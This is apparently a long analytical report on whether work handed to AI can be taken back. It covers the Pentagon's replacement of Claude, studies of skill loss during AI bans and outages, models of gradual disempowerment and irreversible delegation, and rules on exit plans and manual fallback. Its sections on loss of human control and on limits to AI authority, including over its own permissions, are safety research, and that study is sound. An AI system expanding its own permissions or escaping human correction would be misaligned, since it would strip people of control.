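Two courts disagreed about whether the department could lawfully exclude Anthropic. On 27 August the federal court in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean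 break" without first conducting a slow inquiry into every major contractor's use of Claude. Staff and contractors still had to find each use before they could replace it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed similar rulings before. Even if Anthropic wins, the department would be free to choose another vendor, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California made clear when it ruled for the company. To bring Claude back, the department would probably have to repeat certification, rebuilding and retraining. A return is possible, since the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, at the time of the August ruling.

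### A change of supplier under favourable conditions

The BBC's report came 213 days, or about seven months, after the removal order. By then the Pentagon had changed suppliers, which is the weakest form of reversal. That is much faster than Saunders's estimate for certification would suggest. Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked, so officials may have shortened the reviews. Saunders was also talking about replacing whole systems, whereas much of this work put a new model into a platform the military already used.

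Most organisations would find it harder to remove an AI system than the Pentagon did. The order came from the top, and one official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". At least three other companies had suitable models, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Anthropic also kept Claude running throughout the phase-out. A hospital or a water company would have less power over its staff and suppliers, and might find only one product that met its needs.

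It is harder to judge how much of its former capacity the department has recovered. Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. In the spring, one contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models had changed by September, so both descriptions may have been accurate. Saunders expected the replacement to be costly and to reduce productivity, but gave no figure. Palantir had to do some of the rebuilding, and Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

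One official told Vincent that with Claude on a home computer, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Most of that difference probably has little to do with the removal. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which doesn't let users build agents or connect a model to their email.

Apart from the spreadsheets, none of this returned work to people. The department was expanding its use of AI while it removed Claude, and another official had told staff to put every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The seven months therefore provide little evidence about whether the military could analyse intelligence at the same rate without language models, or how long it would take to relearn how to do so.

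Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of its dispute with the supplier, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. He proposed using several models instead. Having a second model already certified should make the next change of supplier considerably faster, because certification was the longest wait in the early estimates. It helps less with workflows unless developers also test them on the second model, which means paying for some of the work twice.

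Several suppliers may also impose similar conditions. OpenAI first accepted the department's terms, then hastily added limits on surveillance after its staff and the public objected. But Judge Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That threat gives the department some control over its suppliers, but it could also discourage companies from supplying it.

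The department will keep depending on whichever companies it chooses, because it wants their new versions. Anthropic told the appeals court that it couldn't turn Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department couldn't use AI "trapped in amber". The majority is right about everyday work, since a model that nobody updates soon falls behind newer ones. But a stored model's answers don't get worse, so an old, certified one might do well enough as a temporary fallback for a few weeks, provided that the contract lets the department keep it and somebody still knows how to use it.

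## What happens to work and skills when AI is taken away

The Pentagon mostly replaced one AI model with another, but researchers have also studied people who lost access because of a national ban, a service failure or an experiment. Most of these studies cover only hours or weeks, and they measure different kinds of losses.

A person may never have learned to do a task, perhaps because AI has always done it for them, or they may have learned but be out of practice. An organisation may no longer employ anyone to do the task, even if many people elsewhere could. Someone who once knew how may need only some practice, but a beginner needs training, and an organisation with no staff for the task has to recruit before it can train anyone.

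### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country for four weeks. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so Italians had hardly had time to lose any skills. The ban is therefore a better test of how much work suffers when people lose a tool they recently got used to than of how much skill they lose by using it.

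Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT using data on over 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where software developers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. About 23 per cent of users produced something on a typical day, and the ban did not significantly change that share. Its only clear overall effect was on closing issues, which are the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Normally 1.4 per cent of users closed an issue on a given day, and the ban reduced that share by almost a third.

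Less experienced users, loosely defined as everyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain shrank over the following days. ChatGPT may have been wasting their time with wrong answers, or distracting them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban using 16 weeks of data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that Italian developers' output fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2 per cent. Bonabi and colleagues say these users had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, but also report that no group's output in those weeks differed significantly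 from its level before the ban.

The later study attributes its disagreement with Kreitmeir and Raschky to the earlier study's short window. That can't be the whole explanation, because the later study's estimate for the first week of the ban, which includes the same four working days, is a fall of about 8 per cent. Its estimates for the second and third weeks are falls of 3 per cent or less, which could easily be chance. The two studies also use different comparison countries and measures of output, and draw the line between beginners and others in different places. Overall, the ban reduced output modestly or not at all, and any loss ended soon after access returned. The two studies' estimates for beginners have opposite signs, so they are weak evidence of how the ban affected that group.

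Both studies may understate what developers would lose without any AI. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also uses OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, though Bonabi and colleagues found no evidence that many developers switched to it. Italians could also get around the ban with software that disguised their location, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for such software suddenly jumped.

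In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9 per cent worse during the four-week ban than shares in less exposed ones. Four weeks of slightly lower output would hardly justify such a large gap, so investors may have feared that the ban would last much longer.

### Four days without a language model

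People now use AI for far more of their work than they did in 2023. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. Ten people completed the study, six of them students. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

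The participants had underestimated how long tasks would take. Some worked overtime, while others accepted lower standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor, decided they didn't have to be perfect. Several avoided asking other people for help because they thought it would be a burden, although some who did ask found people more helpful than the models. The participants also understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and felt the results were more their own.

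Some participants postponed tasks until the study was over, which was sensible because they knew they would have their models back within days. If they had lost the models permanently, they would have had to do those tasks themselves or give them up. The study is therefore better evidence about a temporary fallback than about full restoration. It was also very small, and the researchers chose people who depended heavily on the models and did not measure how much work they completed.

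One undergraduate said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Researchers are finding the same reluctance in larger studies. In February, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that many more developers were declining to join its productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. But if the people who would lose most without AI stay away, experiments will tend to underestimate the loss.

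### When the service goes down

AI outages affect people whether or not they would have volunteered for a study, and such outages have become more common. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which a major AI app received over ten times its usual number of problem reports from American users. Across four apps, it found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

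Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and computing providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu compared it with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. These traders write programs that profit from, for example, small price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records when a trader releases a new program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could separate the traders' development work, which AI might help with, from the trading their finished programs do.

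On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. It was 82 per cent one day later, 66 per cent after two days and 123 per cent after three. Wu interprets this pattern as traders catching up on work that the outages had delayed. This is plausible, but the estimate for the last day is too uncertain to rule out a normal level of releases. Over the four days, the number of accounts averaged about 15 per cent below normal, so traders didn't make up all the lost work in that time.

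During outages, programs that were already running generally kept trading at the normal rate. They have to act within milliseconds, and a language model takes several seconds to answer, so they cannot use one during a trade. But liquidations, in which a program repays part of a borrower's debt in return for discounted collateral, were much rarer, and Wu could not establish why.

Wu can't see which traders use AI, and some may have switched to another provider. Even so, the effect of an outage on infrastructure depends on whether AI writes the software or runs it. An outage delays the next version if a utility's engineers use AI only to write software, but if an AI agent is balancing the grid, as in Xinchang, the balancing stops until somebody takes over.

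Investors also seem to trade less when AI is unavailable. Singapore Management University reports that its researchers found a significant fall in US share trading during eight ChatGPT outages in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimates that private investors traded 5.6 per cent less during outages. An investor can usually wait two hours, so these studies measure dependence on the tool and don't show whether anyone had lost the ability to invest without it.

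Outages at a customer-support operation provide a more direct test of skill. An AI tool there suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore, and raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent. When the tool failed, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, which concludes that it had not deskilled them. The tool had learned from the best agents' conversations, so reading its suggestions was a kind of training. However, the outages were short and the agents still dealt with customers themselves all day, so the result doesn't show what would happen to people who had let AI hold the conversations for them.

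### People who never learned

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. Fifty-two software developers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, worked on two tasks using a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

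The developers with AI scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz and were not significantly faster. Some spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. The developers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin believe they learned by having to fix them.

Scores also differed with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. In the three where developers mostly left the coding or debugging to AI, they averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. In the other three, where they asked for explanations or questioned what the assistant had written, they averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because there were only about four people per pattern, and they chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious developers might have learned more anyway.

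The trial measures a failure to learn rather than the loss of a skill the developers already had. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later. But it tested debugging and reading code, which people need to check an AI system's work or take it over.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial, with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, that had a similar result. Students with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students who had never had AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the tutor. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would not have expected the worse exam results.

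Other trials are more encouraging. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports on a trial of 211 undergraduates who attended two sessions about a week apart. Those who were allowed AI in the first session learned more, and they kept some of that advantage when they no longer had AI. They most often asked it to explain concepts, which may be why they did better than the high-school students. The difference might also come from the subject or the students' age.

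*The generative paradox* (2026) cites four experiments with 3,562 participants in which AI improved people's professional work, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to their later work without it. Participants also felt less motivated and more bored. The lack of consistent carryover doesn't necessarily mean they lost skill, since someone who writes a better report with AI and then an ordinary one without it may be as good a writer as before.

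### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts can get worse comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen.

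The detection rate in these unaided examinations fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. If the estimate of 6 points is right, the doctors missed growths in about one patient in 17 that they would have found if they had examined the patient a few months earlier.

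The main objection is that something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The patients were different, and there was no comparison group of centres that hadn't introduced AI. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, 734 of them using AI, compared with 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found growths in only about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. AI usually raises detection rates in trials, so the later patients may have had fewer growths, or conditions at the centres may have worsened.

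Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation for what happened in Poland. The doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI in the second period, and because the total had risen, that was only 147 fewer than before. If AI did cause the decline, it was probably because they had got used to waiting for the software to point things out. The study didn't follow the doctors further, so we don't know whether that habit would disappear quickly once the AI was gone. This explanation would also weaken the case for keeping people ready to take over by giving them part of the normal work. Ukrainian grid crews stayed competent that way, but the Polish doctors had plenty of unaided work and may have become worse at it anyway.

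### Hiring people back

An organisation can lose a function even if its former staff all remember how to perform it. In February 2024, the Swedish payment company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, starting with a small pilot of remote workers, so that customers could always reach a person.

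Klarna's reversal was only partial. The AI assistant still handled most chats, and Klarna had never stopped using human agents, many of them through outside companies. It therefore still had people who knew the work and could train others. Returning to human agents would have been harder for a firm that had let them all go. Klarna could also recruit from a large pool of experienced people, because customer service is a common job. A grid company looking for dispatchers who know its own network would have no such pool.

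Recruits also need time to learn the job. At the customer-support operation with the AI tool, new agents working without it solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. An organisation that had dismissed 100 agents working at the higher rate would initially need nearly 140 recruits to do the same work. New agents with the tool reached 2.5 in two months, but this faster training would not be possible after a complete withdrawal of AI.

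### How quickly a lost skill returns

Those eight to ten months are how long it takes to learn a job for the first time. People who once knew it would probably be faster, but none of these studies followed anyone until a lost skill came back. Developers' output recovered when ChatGPT returned after the Italian ban, but that doesn't show they had learned to work without it. The trials with students and developers ended after the test.

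For anyone planning to take a function back from AI, how quickly people relearn a skill matters at least as much as how much of it they lost. A hospital could switch off its AI with little preparation if the Polish doctors needed a week to return to their old detection rate, but if they needed a year, the hospital would have to arrange supervision or a second opinion for many patients in the meantime.

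A hospital could measure this by having doctors work without AI for several months and tracking how many growths they found. Researchers would need roughly 800 examinations in each period they compare to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change as large as the Polish one. The four centres did about that many in the three months before AI arrived, so tracking recovery month by month would take around three times as many centres of that size. Some tasks are too rare to measure this way. Few dispatchers ever restart a grid after a total blackout, so a power company would have to use a simulator to test how quickly they relearn it.

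## The argument that step-by-step delegation to AI becomes irreversible

There is so little evidence on relearning that the claim that society may be unable to take work back from AI rests mostly on argument and mathematical models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version. It covers whole economies and states, but its reasoning starts from the same small handoffs of work to AI that a utility or a hospital makes.

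Put together from several authors, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each handoff is sensible for the organisation that makes it.
2. Competition punishes organisations that refuse.
3. People lose skill in, and influence over, work they no longer do.
4. Later handoffs assume that earlier ones will stay in place.
5. Therefore society can't undo the whole, although it could have undone each step at the time.

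### How small steps add up

The first premise needs little defence, since few organisations adopt a tool they expect to make them worse off. An invented example illustrates the second. Two hauliers each charge £100 for a delivery that costs them £95. One hands its planning to AI, cutting its cost per delivery by 8 per cent to £87.40, and lowers its price to £92.40. The other must then adopt AI too, keep its price and lose customers, or match the lower price and lose £2.60 on every delivery.

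Critical infrastructure is less exposed to this pressure, because households can't switch to another water network. A regulator could let a monopoly keep its manual methods and charge customers for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face the pressure anyway, from rivals that use AI in defence and administration.

On the third premise, the evidence of skill loss so far is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so human capacity could shrink before any handoff.

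The fourth premise is the main link between the steps. Suppose a power company lets AI predict storm damage. The predictions are good, so it closes two of its five repair depots. Power cuts still get shorter, and local hospitals buy smaller generators. In the first year, the company could have reversed the decision by giving its forecasters their old job back. Now it would also have to reopen the depots, and the hospitals would need bigger generators, which the company can't order them to buy.

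An AI system can also keep work because other work has been organised around it. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) models an organisation that sends more tasks to the people or AI system with the highest combined score for value for money and fit with the organisation's other work. Fit improves with use. If a team of people scores 1.00 on value for money and an AI system scores 0.95, the people get most of the work at first. Once better fit from years of use has added 0.10 to the AI system's combined score, it gets most of the work, although the people still offer better value for money.

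These premises support the claim that delegation becomes harder to reverse, which is weaker than the conclusion that it becomes irreversible. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, disempowerment is permanent only if people have permanently lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough.

### Lost influence, entanglement and the reversibility threshold

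People could become disempowered without losing any skills. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil states can ignore their citizens. People might still know how to do their old jobs but be unable to use strikes or tax revolts to demand them back. Studies of skill loss can't test this version of the argument, because it concerns bargaining power.

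Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put more emphasis on the harm that switching AI off would cause. They argue that companies using AI set a pace that others can match only by using more AI, until nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. They call this condition irreversible entanglement and compare it with dependence on the power grid, which society can't shut off without immense harm. The comparison also weakens their case, since people depend completely on electricity and still decide who runs the grid and on what terms. Their account is only a few paragraphs long and offers no data on how close any sector is to this condition.

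Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate when delegation to AI becomes irreversible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work.) Sahoo describes governments that keep moving experts from long-term prevention to the latest crisis and leave more decisions to AI. The reversibility threshold is the point beyond which normal institutional processes can't rebuild the lost expertise, because investment in rebuilding it would have to compete with AI that already does the job.

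In Sahoo's model, an institution's capacity *C* changes each year as follows:

*C* next year = *C* × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 if people don't use their capacity)

Here *D* is the share of decisions that the institution delegates. If it delegates all of them, it loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity every year, which leaves about 6 per cent of the original after 15 years and 2 per cent after 20. Sahoo puts the threshold at 15 to 20 years with these rates, and at 8 to 50 years with others.

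The equation has no term that lets capacity grow, so capacity would stay the same even if the institution stopped delegating and put everyone back to work. Sahoo therefore assumes irreversibility rather than deriving it. The historical check is also flawed. It puts American spending on prevention in 2007 at both $150 billion and 86 per cent of the federal budget, but these figures are inconsistent because the budget was over $2.5 trillion.

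The idea of the threshold is more useful than the date. It describes something that people could rebuild but that never gets funded, like the American backup for GPS.

### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer the most developed model of how a skill could disappear. It follows two quantities between 0 and 1: human capability, *H*, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, *D*. Capability changes at the rate

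*dH/dt* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part is learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do, 1 − *D*, and they learn faster when they already have some capability to build on. The small number *ε*, normally 0.01, allows for a little learning from scratch. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up with delegation. Delegation itself changes at the rate

*dD/dt* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

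where *K* is the capability of the AI and 1 is the level of a fully skilled person. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when others delegate. The constants *α*, *β*, *γ* and *δ* set the speed of learning, forgetting, adoption and imitation.

As long as *K* is below 1, this system can settle either in a state where people have full capability and delegate nothing, or in one where they have no capability and delegate everything. Which state it reaches depends on where it starts. When *K* reaches 1, the state with full capability and no delegation stops being stable.

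Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation and an AI that failed 5 per cent of the time. When *K* was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with *K* at 0.85, at 0.16 with *K* at 0.90 and at about 0.05 with *K* at 0.95. They call the value of *K* where the drop is steepest, around 0.85, the critical level of AI capability. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

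An estimate based on scores on four professional tests puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in April 2025. By that measure, AI passed the critical level years ago.

But the critical level depends on the starting conditions. The simulated people started with about 80 per cent capability and delegated a tenth of their tasks. When Park and colleagues started the equations at 95 per cent capability and 2 per cent delegation, people stayed close to full capability for every value of *K* below 1. A highly skilled workforce that delegates cautiously could apparently keep its skills alongside much better AI than the figure of 0.85 suggests.

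The data behind the model are also thin. Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting to a single observation in each of four fields. One of those observations is the disputed fall in detection by Polish colonoscopists. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. Almost all of that period came before ChatGPT. They accept that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of a threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

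### One path down and back

Suppose people start at 80 per cent capability and delegate everything for 100 time units. Take *α* as 0.05 and *ε* as 0.01, as Park and colleagues do, and *β* as 0.05, which is within the range they test. With *D* at 1 nobody learns anything, and capability falls to

0.8 × *e*^(−0.05 × 100) = 0.005

or half a per cent. Then someone takes the AI away. *D* drops to 0, forgetting stops, and the time needed to climb from *H*₀ to *H*₁ is

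*t* = ln[(*H*₁ + *ε*)(1 − *H*₀) / ((1 − *H*₁)(*H*₀ + *ε*))] / (*α*(1 + *ε*))

| Time since the AI was removed | Human capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 80 | 46% |
| 110 | 80% |

Recovery takes about as long as the decline did. Learning speeds up as capability returns, but it starts so slowly that anyone who checked after 20 time units might well conclude that the skill was gone for good. Getting back to 80 per cent would take at most about 119 units, however long people had delegated.

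Park and colleagues are far more pessimistic. In their supplement, they say that going from zero to half of full capability would take about 2,000 time units, and conclude that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. But their own equation gives about 92 units. A full recovery would take 2,000 units if learning stayed at its initial speed. Elsewhere they report 77.8 units, which matches starting at 1 per cent of full capability instead of zero.

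Their estimates from the school scores don't support the claim either. Learning is much slower in these estimates, with *α* at 0.013, so capability takes about 350 units to rise from zero to one half, which is centuries if a unit is a year. But forgetting is also slower, with *β* at 0.004. A decade of complete delegation would reduce capability by only about 4 per cent, and people who started at 80 per cent would regain what they lost in roughly 14 years.

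The trap in the model comes mainly from people's choices. When they have almost no capability and good AI is available, they see no reason to do a task themselves, so they never start the slow process of building skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's (2026) model, from *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, anyone with any skill left recovers completely if they stop delegating and keep to it. People get trapped at low skill only when they rely more on AI whenever it outperforms them.

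That is a real danger for an organisation that expects its staff to drift back to doing the work themselves. It is less of an obstacle to an order from the top, like the Pentagon's, that removes a system for everyone at once.

### Relearning from records, other countries or AI

The argument so far assumes that learning depends on the capability people still have. This is plausible for a craft that only its practitioners can teach, but less so for documented work. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a different rule, in which people learn faster the further they are from mastery, so those with no skill can still acquire it.

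Using the same learning rate of 0.05, and no AI, the choice of assumption changes the time from zero to half of full capability a good deal:

| What people can learn from | Time units |
|---|---|
| Only their own remaining capability (*ε* = 0) | Never |
| Very little else (*ε* = 0.01) | 92 |
| Good records and training programmes (*ε* = 0.10) | 45 |
| A great deal else (*ε* = 0.25) | 29 |
| Learning doesn't depend on remaining capability | 14 |

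Park and colleagues conclude from their own version of this test that governments should maintain documentation, training and apprenticeships, and keep *ε* above about 0.10. Nobody has measured *ε* for a power company, so the target is hard to apply. Still, manuals and training programmes are cheap compared with a full workforce.

Hiring experts from abroad lets a country skip the slowest part of recovery. If a country with no capability hires enough of them to start at 10 per cent, it reaches one half in 42 time units instead of 92. This only works if some other country has kept the skill, so it matters that Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global. Countries that delegate the same function at the same time, perhaps to the same few suppliers, can't count on one another for experts.

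Workers could also learn from AI, as the new customer-support agents did. A utility that planned to withdraw its AI over several years could first use it to train the people who would replace it. But Huang and Vishnoi found that the low-skill trap persists even when people learn something from the AI while they delegate.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a harsher case, in which a skill that has fallen below a certain level keeps falling even after people stop using AI. This is hysteresis in the full sense. Apprenticeships or deliberate retraining, which somebody has to pay for, can still lift the skill back above that level, after which it recovers on its own.

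### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Many people who have dealt with a benefits office or a monopoly would disagree. If institutions never served people very well, there is less to lose by handing their work to AI, and some handoffs might improve matters. Kulveit and colleagues reply that they claim only that certain mechanisms keep institutions somewhat responsive and that AI threatens those mechanisms, not that institutions are just or satisfy everyone. This narrower claim is enough for their argument. But the objection also gives optimists reason for concern, because institutions that respond poorly to people now are less likely to notice a bad handoff and reverse it.

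Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and that people in them hardly resist as their influence disappears. Jedlička expects the path to branch and sometimes reverse, because real societies argue, organise and change course. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that using one institution to restrain another may only move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people regain their income but come to depend on the government.

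The history of cash supports both sides. Swedes and Norwegians pushed back with laws to protect cash, but only after most people had stopped using it. Jedlička also includes lock-in among the forces that shape new technology, so the disagreement is about how often resistance succeeds and how soon it comes.

Competition between suppliers is a more practical defence. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies had suitable models, and a customer who can switch suppliers has some power over prices and terms. But the companies were competing to do the work with AI, and none offered to return it to people. Although competition reduces dependence on any one company, it may well increase dependence on AI by making it cheaper and better.

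AI would probably also make old methods cheaper to restore, though the models of skill don't include this effect. It could write a manual from years of maintenance logs, or replace software that nobody supports any more. It helps less with restoring depots, vehicles and generators. It also doesn't make people want the old method back, because AI that makes manual work cheaper to rebuild usually makes automated work cheaper still.

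People who delegate a task can spend the time on something else, so delegating doesn't always reduce their overall capability. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. People became slightly more capable overall when the AI was good at only one skill and they moved their effort to the other, but they lost both skills when the AI was good at both.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether losing particular abilities means losing control altogether. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. Energy ministers have never known how to balance a grid by hand, but they can still decide how much of its power should come from coal. To keep that control, they need some way to find out whether the grid is doing what they asked.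 If AI also writes and checks the reports, it becomes harder to tell whether the ministers' control is real or just a formality.

### Handoffs that people may want to keep

Perhaps some handoffs to AI should be permanent. If self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, returning to human driving would cause more deaths, and if nobody wanted to go back, that wouldn't be evidence that society was trapped.

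This question set off a public dispute in November 2026. On the 25th, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. The report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. It quoted several critics, including Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Wang had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society.

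Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

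Amodei's distinction is sensible for any single task. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, it may not hold for thousands of tasks together, because a society could let AI complete one task after another and end up governed by AI without ever choosing to be.

Shu and Wei would instead let AI take over a great deal of work but give it no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, no direct control of critical resources such as energy systems, and no power to expand its own permissions. A self-driving car might meet these conditions, but the dispatch agent in Xinchang probably would not, because it orders hydropower units to stop.

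## Rules, staged handoffs and the cost of keeping a fallback

Shu and Wei have only proposed their limits on what AI may control. Existing government rules are more modest and mostly help organisations leave a supplier or get through a failure. Two American regulators have tried handing work to AI in stages, and one has already taken some of it back.

### Exit plans, stop buttons and manual operation

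Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union must by law plan how they would leave a supplier whose computing service supports a critical or important function. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), requires them to prepare for the supplier to fail or its service to deteriorate. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or in-house. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

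Under the Act, a bank that uses an AI model to screen card payments for fraud needs a plan for moving to another model, but it doesn't have to keep the staff who used to review suspicious payments. The Act therefore mainly ensures that the bank can change suppliers. It also requires contingency measures, which could include a temporary fallback.

Firms must test their exit plans "sufficiently", in proportion to their size and risk. That could mean discussing the plan in a meeting or running real payments through the alternative for a weekend. The weekend test is much more likely to find the small incompatibilities that slow down a replacement.

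The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more kinds of infrastructure. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. People overseeing such a system must be able to override its output and stop it safely. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

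A temporary fallback needs a stop button, but it also needs people who can do the work once the system is off. The Act requires overseers to have the competence and training to supervise the system, but they may not be the people who could do its work. The manufacturer has to assess whether the system meets the requirements, but that assessment doesn't include having a crew run a water network by hand.

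The most direct official advice on manual operation is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch.

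The agencies also advise operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to make sure contracts let them disable AI features. They say engineers should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound of a machine. They advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, and think language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

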